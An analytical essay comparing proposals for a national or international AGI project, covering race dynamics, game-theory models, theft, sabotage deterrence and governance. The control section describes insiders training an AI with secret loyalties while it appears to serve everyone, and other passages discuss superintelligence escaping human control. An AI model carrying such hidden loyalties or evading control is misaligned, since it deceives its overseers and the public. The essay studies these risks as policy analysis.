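Chip controls have the best chance of passing soon. Members of both parties want to add new limits to the annual defense bill before the current Congress ends, and the leaders of both parties in the House support this. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. If it passed, the administration could no longer approve such sales on its own, and the United States would have adopted the part of the commission's 2024 advice that does not require a government AGI program.

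## What a single project would do to the race, to secrecy and to the balance of power

No government has yet merged its AI companies, so researchers have to reason from assumptions about what would happen. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) goes through the likely effects and tentatively concludes that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would put too much power in one place. Forethought calls the study a rough research note and warns readers against being very confident that centralizing would be good.

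The study concludes with fair confidence that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies and concentrate power, but it is unsure how large either effect would be. It does not settle whether the project would intensify the race with China or make theft less likely.

### Racing among Western developers

If there were only one American project, no American company could get ahead of another by skipping safety tests. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. A merger would also end the safety benefits of competition. Competing companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products when customers can tell the difference.

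Supporters of centralization have a better argument from probability. If three companies each ran an independent 5% risk of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%, compared with 5% for a single project. This comparison somewhat overstates the single project's advantage. Companies with similar methods would tend to fail for the same reasons, and a project with three times the computing power might reach dangerous systems sooner. Several developers would also have more chances to find a reliable method of control and share it. But a shared discovery can't undo a disaster that has already happened, so the argument still largely holds.

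Other supporters think the debate is pointless because centralization will happen anyway. They say training will become too expensive for more than one developer, or the leader will automate its research and leave everyone behind, or the government will step in for security reasons. Forethought doubts all three arguments. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A regulator could keep a leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The regulator could also make it sell competitors the weights of models that took a tenth as much computing to train. And a government can protect its security interests through contracts, as it does with weapons makers.

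### How large an American project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much computing power a US project could gather. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips, and spend about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. They concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4.

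They checked the figure in two ways. First, they estimated that NASA took about 0.8% of US gross domestic product at the peak of Apollo, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Levin and Maas had put the share at 0.4%. They assumed three years of spending at the higher level, with 80% going to hardware and each year's chips giving 30% more computing per dollar. With the chips running at 40% of their capacity, a 100-day run would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For the second check, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2023) and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

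Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho don't expect power to be the main obstacle, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

A run of this size would come about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips American companies already have would provide roughly half of that gain without new money, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, or about a year's normal growth. However, Berg and Ho assume political support and investment, and admit that the project might hit other obstacles. Engineers usually need trial runs at intermediate sizes, which take time. Large orders would push up the price of chips. A war over Taiwan might persuade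 the government to start a project, but it would also threaten the project's supply of chips.

Private companies have since spent more than this project was estimated to cost. Four of them made at least $350 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2025 alone. Much of the computing power this money buys serves customers or belongs to companies that don't train frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, an elevenfold increase in two years.

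Consolidation is therefore most of what the government could still add, and it is worth about a year by Berg and Ho's estimate. A government project also looks unable to meet their deadline, because that depended on three years of concentrated spending up to 2027, and the US government had not started by December 2026.

### What happens to the lead

Speeding up helps a country in a race only if its rival doesn't speed up as much. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months on its present course and China in 31, an American lead of 7 months. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for other figures.

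| Who works 20% faster | US arrives after | China arrives after | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Only the United States | 20 months | 31 months | 11 months |
| Both | 20 months | 25.8 months | 5.8 months |
| Only China | 24 months | 25.8 months | 1.8 months |

Even if both countries speed up by the same percentage, the American lead shrinks, because China has more work left and so saves more months. If China worked 20% faster, the United States would have to work about 27% faster to keep its 7-month lead. If the merger instead made American work 10% slower, China would finish almost a month ahead.

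Forethought gives reasons to expect any of these outcomes. Pooled computing power would speed the project up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China's policy has so far centered on adopting AI, but a single Western project might prompt China to create one of its own, and China might be better at it. China might also try to delay the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

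The best reply is that China may lack the chips to respond. Forethought lists this as one way its own guess could be wrong, and a surprisingly efficient American merger as another. Either could give the United States a larger lead and less reason to rush. So the case for a project depends partly on chip controls.

Forethought points out that a government that created a project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the critical moment, even with a longer lead.

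### Theft and secrecy

Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from than several companies, because it would have fewer security systems to break into, more money to spend on each, and easier access to government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks would probably come earlier and be more serious. Each additional building and employee also gives spies another chance, so a project much larger than all the companies it replaced combined could have more weak points than they had.

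Security is nevertheless one of the better arguments for centralization, since Harris and Harris found the companies' security so weak that they doubted the United States had a lead to protect. Supporters add that with several developers, more people can leak secrets or spy. But a merged project would employ many of the same people, and the government could provide or require strict security at several companies. Forethought thinks companies would pay for it if they had to do so to stay in such a profitable market. It concedes that it has no special expertise in security and that good enough security may be possible only for a single project.

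On balance, the study predicts that centralization would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive. Keeping model weights from terrorists would reduce misuse but would not help preserve the lead over China.

The United States could not keep the project's existence secret either. Katzke and Futerman expect its energy use, construction, supply chains and hiring to reveal it, and a site that uses more power than New York City would be hard to hide. Concentrating the work in a few guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

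### The Manhattan Trap as a game

Katzke and Futerman argue from the race advocates' own assumption that superintelligence would give the country that builds it a decisive military advantage. That assumption is demanding because superintelligence would have to increase the country's power suddenly, before rivals could match or interrupt its progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, or a country that lost the race could still threaten retaliation.

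Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing the race, because a system that can defeat every military can also defeat the military of the country that built it. Losing control would also be more likely, because such a quick leap would leave researchers almost no time to adapt their methods of control.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can model how the United States and China each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. Suppose each country gets 4 points if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, while a country that restrains itself when the other races gets 0. The kind of game they are in then depends on how many points a country gets for racing when the other restrains itself.

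If a country gets 5 for racing while its rival holds back, racing is always its better choice. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 4 if both had held back. Many race advocates see the contest with China as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

If racing alone is worth 3, a country that trusts its rival does better by showing restraint. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than one half. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is also stable because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

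In Katzke and Futerman's example, a country's payoff is 10 if both countries restrain themselves, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone restrains itself. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these payoffs, a country should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that a treaty could hold even if inspections were far from perfect. That follows from the payoffs, but the payoffs are based on the assumption that superintelligence is very dangerous to whoever builds it.

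One of their examples also shows how a careful government could decide to build superintelligence. In it, the United States is close to developing superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. A treaty would change that decision only if inspections were good enough to bring the chance of China building one below 10%, which is a stricter requirement than one would expect from the one-in-nine figure.

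### How much risk changes the game

Race advocates and safety advocates can agree on every other payoff in the game and still disagree about the payoff for racing alone, which depends on whether the winner would control what it had built. Suppose a win under full control is worth 6 points and a loss of control is worth minus 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. At a 10% risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 5 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, it is worth 3 and they are in a trust dilemma. The game changes at 20%, when racing alone is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint.

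*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for the risk of disaster above which racing alone is worse than nobody building superintelligence. If a controlled win is better than that baseline by *W* and a disaster is worse than it by *D*, the limit is *W*/(*W* + *D*). The limit is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

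*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to race advocates such as Hunter Ash, who thinks restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster is well over 50%. He argues that a country can hold back its nuclear weapons and still retaliate if attacked, but a country that doesn't build AGI has nothing to retaliate with. The essay answers that the risk threshold for restraint doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, and that a threshold of 50% would mean a disaster was no worse than winning was good.

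The answer is correct about the limit, but Ash's worry still applies to how far a country must trust its rival. In an example where a win is worth 1, a disaster is worth minus 9 and the risk of disaster is 20%, a country that values losing the race at minus 1 should hold back once it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If it values losing at minus 5, the threshold rises to 71%. Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty is also about trust, because he thinks breaking out of one would be so easy, and the reward so great, that no agreement would be stable in a close race.

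Another doubt from readers of the essay was that the person deciding might value winning so much, for instance as a chance to escape aging and death, that a much higher risk could seem acceptable.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result from more neutral assumptions. In its model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each can work carefully or accelerate. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, each loses *c* because of the extra danger. A careful country beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before *c* is subtracted, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*.

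Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country beats an accelerating rival a quarter of the time. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If acceleration by either country does harm of 1 to each, both race. If the harm is 3, both can keep to careful work, provided each believes the other will. Once one accelerates, the other suffers that harm anyway and loses nothing more by accelerating too. A national project that made acceleration much more effective would lower *x*, the careful country's chance of winning, and so increase the temptation to accelerate.

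Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Careful work must then bring better returns than racing in the rounds before AGI, and the difference must be larger the more likely AGI is in the next round. If the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost by 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a return 0.11 higher per round is enough. At a 50% chance, it must be 1 point higher. This is a reason to negotiate early, while AGI is less likely to arrive in the next round. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

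*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares a country that races, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, with one that pauses for maximum safety. Its formulas imply that two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest would both keep to a joint pause if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Neither would pause alone unless losing control were about 9 times as bad.

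Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. It would pause alone once the ratio reached 1.4, but the country behind would join the pause only once it reached 3.6. Between those figures, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it. A project that lengthened the American lead could make the United States more careful and China less careful.

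The study has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A country that "pauses" in the study's model can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration chose voluntary agreements.

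Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, a country would gain less by racing alone and restraint would be easier, but Katzke and Futerman's warning about war would also be weaker.

None of these models can be used to estimate the risk itself. They also mostly assume that both countries agree on how large it is, which may be their weakest assumption. If China thinks the risk is 30% and the United States thinks it is 10%, then in the example above the United States will race whatever China does, and China, knowing this, will race too. Safety advocates therefore have to persuade both governments of the risk.

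### The threat of sabotage

A rival that expects to lose could also try to sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes this kind of situation as one in which each country holds back because it knows that others might interfere if it tried to pull ahead. The threat alone may keep progress slow. A single national project would be the obvious target, since disabling it would stop the country's whole effort.

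Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival government might risk attacking American data centers rather than accept permanent submission. An attack could start a nuclear war, but a cyberattack or a limited strike might not. They cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. They see only three ways a project could avoid provoking an attack. The rival might not realize what superintelligence means, in which case there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which they think is nearly impossible. Or the rival might still hope to win, which means that the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

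A national project meant to buy time would need a comfortable lead before it could pause, but that lead would also make China feel that it had to act. Good security makes the problem worse. China has little need to attack if it can keep pace by stealing the weights, but if its spies can't get them, force may look like its only remaining option.

The best reply is that the threat of sabotage may be too unreliable to restrain anyone. Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it works only if countries can see and reach one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but too weak to stop foreign governments, whereas Harris and Harris want the project to keep both out. Projects could also become harder to see if developers learned to train advanced models on far fewer chips. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute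 has argued that the scheme must change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

A rival would also have to guess when to strike. It might wait until the superintelligence already existed, or strike early and start a war over a system that would never have worked. Race advocates can add that American nuclear weapons deter an attack on American soil. This argument is stronger for open attacks than for cyberattacks that are hard to trace.

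*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Such a war would endanger the chip factories that both sides depend on.

Researchers disagree about when the danger is greatest. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether it lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States prepare without trying to win the race or slow anyone down. It would make its AI industry more resilient, develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons and keep its options open. Much of this would be useful even if the government never started a project, but it would not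 change the race between companies.

### A national project compared with the alternatives

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher, compares a US national project with three other courses. Barnett and Scher favor one in which governments build the means to halt advanced AI development worldwide and eventually use them. In another, private companies continue with little interference, much as they do now. In the third, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. The paper rates each course on four dangers, including locking in something harmful, such as a permanent dictatorship.

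| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project is better than the present course only at preventing misuse, because one guarded project can keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. It is no better at preventing a loss of control, and it makes war and dictatorship more likely.

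The project would face seven difficult tasks. It would have to keep its lead, prevent terrorists from obtaining its technology and avoid war. It would also have to overcome any limits in hardware or software, keep its systems under control and turn its advantage in AI into decisive power over other countries. Finally, it would have to prevent anyone from using it to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher think some of these tasks are so hard that the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous. Even if each task had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all seven would be slightly less than half. Some of the tasks also conflict, because seeking decisive power over other countries could easily provoke a war.

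The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they believe that near-term superintelligence would escape human control by default. Their preferred course, a halt, also scores well partly because they rated it as if governments had already put it in place. They admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would not be a complete strategy.

A supporter of a national project would do better to challenge the definition behind Barnett and Scher's scores than to dispute each score. They define the project as one in which the US government races and tries to gain control of AI development everywhere. A project that had to stop unless its staff could show that the next step was safe, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would deserve a lower risk rating for loss of control than a group of competing companies, because it could actually stop. It would still look threatening to China unless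 China could check that the rule was really in force.

### Who would control the project

Forethought opposes centralization mainly because of the danger of a coup. A single project could more easily keep the most advanced AI for its own use, since no competitor would have anything similar and the project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to survive. People inside it could also give those systems secret loyalties, training an AI to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Outside experts would be less likely to notice this than if there were several companies, because almost everyone able to detect the problem would work for the project. The project would also be so close to the government that the two could no longer check each other.

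Some of this would happen without anyone planning a coup. Competition pushes companies to sell better products to more people at lower prices. A monopoly lacks that pressure, so Forethought expects businesses, universities and ordinary people to have less access to powerful AI and therefore less influence. Katzke and Futerman add that a project built quickly and in secret would give the public no say in how it used its power, which undermines the claim that it defends democracy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers it possible that the first project to build AGI would in practice become a world government if AI progress accelerated enough.

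The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that an elected government is a better choice than a chief executive if someone must control superintelligence. This is convincing if one company is about to leave the others behind, because power would be just as concentrated without a government project, and investors would be the only check. It is less convincing while several companies are close together. A government already has an army and a police force, and a project would also give it control of the most advanced AI.

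The United States could also build checks into the project, such as forbidding it to fund political campaigns or invest in the media, requiring it to publish its risk assessments, and letting private companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought welcomes such rules but has seen no plan that looks strong enough, and it asks what would stop a project with that much power from ignoring them. The project would not lose customers by withholding its technology, as a company would, so the rules would work only if somebody enforced them. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. That would help only if outsiders could confirm that nobody had trained it to make exceptions.

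How much all this matters depends on how likely one thinks the other disasters are. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that doesn't act as people intend at under 10%. It says that many people's estimates are higher and that a higher figure could reverse its conclusion. Barnett and Scher think the risk is far higher, but they reject the project too, because they expect it to race.

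Forethought's most practical suggestion is to keep the central project small. It would carry out only the initial, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Experts outside the project would have systems strong enough to help them examine its work, and no single organization would control all access to advanced AI. But sharing would also put valuable models in more places, and a government worried about Chinese theft would be under constant pressure to stop.

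## Where the proposals agree and where they part

A central project's effects on the race, secrecy and the balance of power depend on its design, and the main designs have little in common. The table compares five of them: the program that the USCC recommended in 2024; the national project that Aschenbrenner describes in *Situational Awareness*; MAGIC; the European laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations designed; and the allied "Intelsat for AGI" that Forethought drafted.

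| | USCC program | Aschenbrenner's project | MAGIC | European CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Several companies under government contracts | One joint venture of merged companies and government | One international laboratory, or a few linked ones | One public institute with its own staff and outside teams | One or more companies that the project hires |
| Who owns | Not stated; contracts alone would leave the companies private | The partners; shares not stated | Not stated; member states support it | An EU body that member countries control | The project; the US holds 52% and eight allies 15% |
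| Who is excluded | China; allies have no role | Adversaries | No country from membership, but most from the research | Lower-tier members, from sensitive technology | Countries that break the training limit, from AI trade |
| Other developers | Continue, with lower priority for supplies | Merge at home; must not build superintelligence abroad | May not train above 10²⁴ FLOP | Continue and compete | Need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |
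| What is secret | Not stated | Core research and model weights | Nearly all research until reviewed | Sensitive work only | Model weights, split among founders |
| What would stop the work | No condition stated | The leaders' judgment | Failure to prove a system safe | A decision by member countries, with expert advice | A safety policy still to be agreed; shutdown switches |
| Who benefits | The United States; sharing not mentioned | The US and allies, with peaceful uses for others | All members, by no set formula | Mainly Europe's economy | Investors, plus 10% for countries that obey the limit |

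The commission's column has so many gaps because its recommendation was short. Aschenbrenner admits to gaps in his own proposal. He considers the project's organization and its checks and balances possibly the most important open question, and complains that "scarcely any attention" has gone into them. He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, since Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. He also notes that his joint venture would leave an unusual amount of power in private hands, since private companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one.

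### One training run under five plans

The proposals would have different effects on a company about to start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times what GPT-4 needed. Under the commission's program, the government could offer the company a multiyear contract and prioritize its chip orders. Under MAGIC, its cloud provider would have to block the run, which is a hundred times the limit. Forethought's treaty would let the run go ahead without permission because its limit is ten times higher than the run. Aschenbrenner expects the company to have already merged into the national effort, whose leaders would decide whether to start the run. The European plan would affect the company only by adding a competitor.

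All five plans would spend public money on building advanced AI, but they agree on little else. The commission would pay companies to develop it faster, while MAGIC would forbid them to continue developing it. Both plans include a large public AGI project, but a legislator who backed both for that reason would be funding and outlawing the same work.

Hausenloy and colleagues defend the ban with the example of leaded gasoline. Unleaded fuel was less competitive at first, and it caught up because governments phased out leaded fuel. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer AI designs to need the same help. They describe their aim as "careful stewardship" rather than absolute prohibition, so they want someone to build powerful AI eventually.

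Aschenbrenner, Hausenloy and colleagues, and Forethought also agree that most of the world should give up the most advanced AI work. This is the closest that a race advocate and the safety advocates come to wanting the same institution, but they disagree about who should hold the monopoly and what would require the holder to stop.

### If a rival offers a verified halt

Suppose China offers to stop all training above an agreed limit and admit inspectors to its data centers if the United States does the same.

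In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", citing the history of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. If both had agreed to give up all their nuclear weapons, either could have dominated the other by secretly having a few. He thinks a halt on AI would carry the same risk as total disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

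Good inspections would answer part of this objection, since the cheating he fears most is a secret crash program. If inspectors could detect one within two weeks, the other country could restart before it fell far behind, but his objection would hold if detection took six months. He does not say how fast detection would have to be. He wants a deal with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win, so he would presumably turn down an offer made while the outcome was still uncertain.

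The commission did not provide for such an offer. A program for "racing to" AGI would have little reason to accept one, and Congress would have to change the program's purpose first. The multiyear contracts would also make stopping expensive, because companies would have built data centers expecting years of payments. These are inferences from the few terms the commission did set.

China's offer is close to the moratorium that Hausenloy and colleagues want, with members checking one another's enforcement. But the laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would keep working above the limit. China would have to accept that exception, and it probably would not without a say in how the laboratory was run.

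Under Forethought's treaty, a country that verifiably stops frontier training counts as "in good standing" and receives a share of the profits. The treaty does not require the project to stop in return. A mutual halt would probably require amending the treaty, which takes two thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary of the rules, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Washington alone, or any four allies together, could therefore block the amendment.

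Europe would not be the main party to such an offer, and a deal between the United States and China could leave it without the "seat at the table" that Pataki and Reddel want for it in *EU needs a CERN moment*. But the EU might still gain from a halt. The Centre for Future Generations warns that catching up becomes more expensive the longer Europe waits. If the leaders stopped at a fixed limit, a European laboratory would have time to reach it.

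### If safety tests fail while the lead is six months

The case of a six-month lead is the most realistic, because that is roughly the current American lead. Aschenbrenner suggests using a lead for safety either by delaying, for example by six months, or by moving a large share of the project's computing power from building more capable systems to working out how to control them. A six-month delay would use up the whole lead. If the project put half its computing power into safety for six months, and its progress slowed by half as a result, it would lose about three months.

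He calls a two-year lead healthy. With a two-month lead, he writes, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race. He gives no advice for a six-month lead. Moving computing power seems to fit his reasoning better than a full stop, but a president could also follow his text and decide that six months was too close to two months.

MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence. The size of its lead would not affect this decision, because the law would forbid anyone else from doing the same work.

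Under the commission's program, which has no safety condition, the companies would probably still make the choice unless officials had written a stopping rule into their contracts.

Forethought's draft requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy" that two thirds of the votes must approve. The founders could write a strict rule for failed tests into that policy, but they have not yet done so. The list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not training the next one, so without such a rule the United States could apparently order that training with its 52% of the votes. The allies could block the public release of an unsafe model, but the project could still use it internally to build a stronger one. A worried ally might then use the shutdown switches, which Forethought intended for use if the United States seized the project.

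The European laboratory would have no lead to lose. Its member countries would also have a commercial reason to hold back the model, because they want customers to trust it. That reason applies less to research inside the laboratory, which customers never see.

### If the lead disappears

China could close the gap through its own research or by stealing the newest weights. Even if the United States finished slightly ahead, Aschenbrenner thinks the result would likely be "a pyrrhic victory", because both countries would be inventing weapons that repeatedly upset the military balance. He also expects each side to be strongly tempted to attack the other's computing clusters. He proposes to avoid these dangers by keeping a large lead, so his safety argument for a national project holds only while the United States has one.

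The commission set no target for the size of the lead, so losing the lead would not change the terms of its program. Congress would probably see that as a reason to spend more.

MAGIC could lose its lead only if someone broke the ban or trained an equally capable model below the limit. In response, its members would cut off an offender's supply of chips and lower the limit. *Taking control* also makes the laboratory itself responsible for preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI, which a research body could hardly do without its members' police and intelligence services. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whether the laboratory should keep waiting for proof of safety if an illegal project is overtaking it. Waiting would no longer keep the world safe, but hurrying would make the laboratory one of the competing developers it was meant to replace.

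Forethought hopes to avoid a close race by funding much larger training runs, and its draft has no special rule for handling one. The allies would probably gain influence if the race became closer, because the United States would need their chipmaking machines and researchers more. The European laboratory would start behind either way, so its plan would not have to change.

### If the project succeeds first

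Success would come at different times under different plans. Forethought counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, and would leave disputed cases to a committee. A highly capable system that cost more than the people it replaced would not qualify, though it might meet the commission's definition, which doesn't mention cost. MAGIC's first success would be a provably safe model no more capable than existing ones, which would give its members no military advantage.

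The commission did not say what the United States should do once its program had reached its goal. Aschenbrenner did, and he expects an overwhelming victory. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000, largely because the coalition's technology was decades ahead. He thinks superintelligence could even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. The United States would use this power to protect its infrastructure, stop dangerous projects elsewhere and make its offer to China, but China could do little if the United States later broke its promises.

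He also expects developers to release the weights of models a couple of years behind the best, which would spread the benefits beyond the project.

Forethought's proposal would put tighter limits on the winner. The project would own the models and could transfer the rights to a private company only with two thirds of the votes. The AI could not be loyal to a single country or person. Countries that had obeyed the training limit would also be promised a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable.

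These promises share a weakness with Aschenbrenner's. Forethought relies on the example of Intelsat, in which the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes as the network grew. But Forethought also notes that Intelsat could not work without other countries' consent, because it needed ground stations on their territory. A country with superintelligence might not need that consent.

The European laboratory would succeed if it built trustworthy general-purpose AI that European companies and public services used, whether or not the laboratory came first. The Centre for Future Generations has called for a system to share the benefits and for openness to international partnerships. A laboratory with that aim would need a plan in case somebody else achieved world dominance, though it does not need a plan to achieve dominance itself.

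### Three readings of the disagreement

Some of the proposals suggest that race advocates and safety advocates want opposite things, but Aschenbrenner fits this division badly, because he is prepared to give up part of a lead for the sake of safety. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) explains how to secure American domination, and its first recommendation is to set up "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hausenloy and colleagues, by contrast, say that their laboratory's job is not to build the most powerful models as soon as possible. The commission's program also fits the division.

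A second reading is that winning is a means to control, because moving fast now makes it possible to slow down later. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead that it can "cash in" if it needs time. With its treaty, Forethought similarly accepts an earlier AGI in return for the ability to pause.

The difficulty is that the larger training runs come first, while the pause depends on what officials decide years later, under pressure. A plan that really made winning a means to control would say how much of the lead to give up and on what evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such a rule, under which development stops unless there is a convincing safety case. Aschenbrenner expresses only an intention to give up some of the lead, and the commission did not express even that. Without a rule, nobody can tell in advance whether a government is racing so that it can slow down later.

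According to the third reading, both camps want people to survive and stay free but disagree about facts. Aschenbrenner believes that controlling systems smarter than people is "a solvable problem" (chapter summary) and that a treaty would fail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that superintelligence built too early could cause human extinction, and that the United States and China could verify a halt. The agreement they propose would preserve access to today's safe AI applications and last only until development could proceed without that risk.

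With different facts, each side would have reason to want a different policy, without giving up any values. If learning to control superintelligence took twenty years and inspectors could catch cheaters within days, a two-year lead would do Aschenbrenner little good and a treaty would serve him better. If learning to control it took six months and China was certain to cheat, Scher and colleagues would have reason to want a lead. Aschenbrenner argues for freedom partly because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. He fears a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police, much as Forethought fears a coup by the people who run a central project.

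Still, people who agreed on every probability could disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction will accept more risk than someone who thinks it would be bad but survivable. Aschenbrenner writes that if the United States and its allies lose the race, "we risk it all." The commissioners' replies to Axios also suggest that which government gets AGI matters to them in itself.

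The third reading best explains the dispute between Aschenbrenner and the advocates of a treaty, and it implies that better evidence about inspections and the control of AI could bring them closer together. No decision in the commission's program as written depends on such evidence, so Congress would have to add that condition before the evidence could have the same effect there.

### Pacing and outside oversight

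Some who want to win the race do not propose a central project. The Trump administration relies on private companies, and the Special Competitive Studies Project asks for several programs, not one. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead, partly for safety, but its 23 recommendations do not include a merger, a national laboratory or a takeover. It does not argue against centralization, either.

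Its recommendations respond to an open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were worried about AI systems that do AI research. They assumed that the companies were close to fully automating this work, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down was a good way to deal with the danger.

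The Institute for Progress finds some evidence for the first assumption. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028, and a simple model by the research organization METR projects that more than 99% of tasks will be automated by 2032. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time. But Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August 2026. The Institute for Progress considers the other two assumptions harder to measure and notes that the letter gives no specific justification for any of the three. It also wants better evidence than open letters and companies' private studies.

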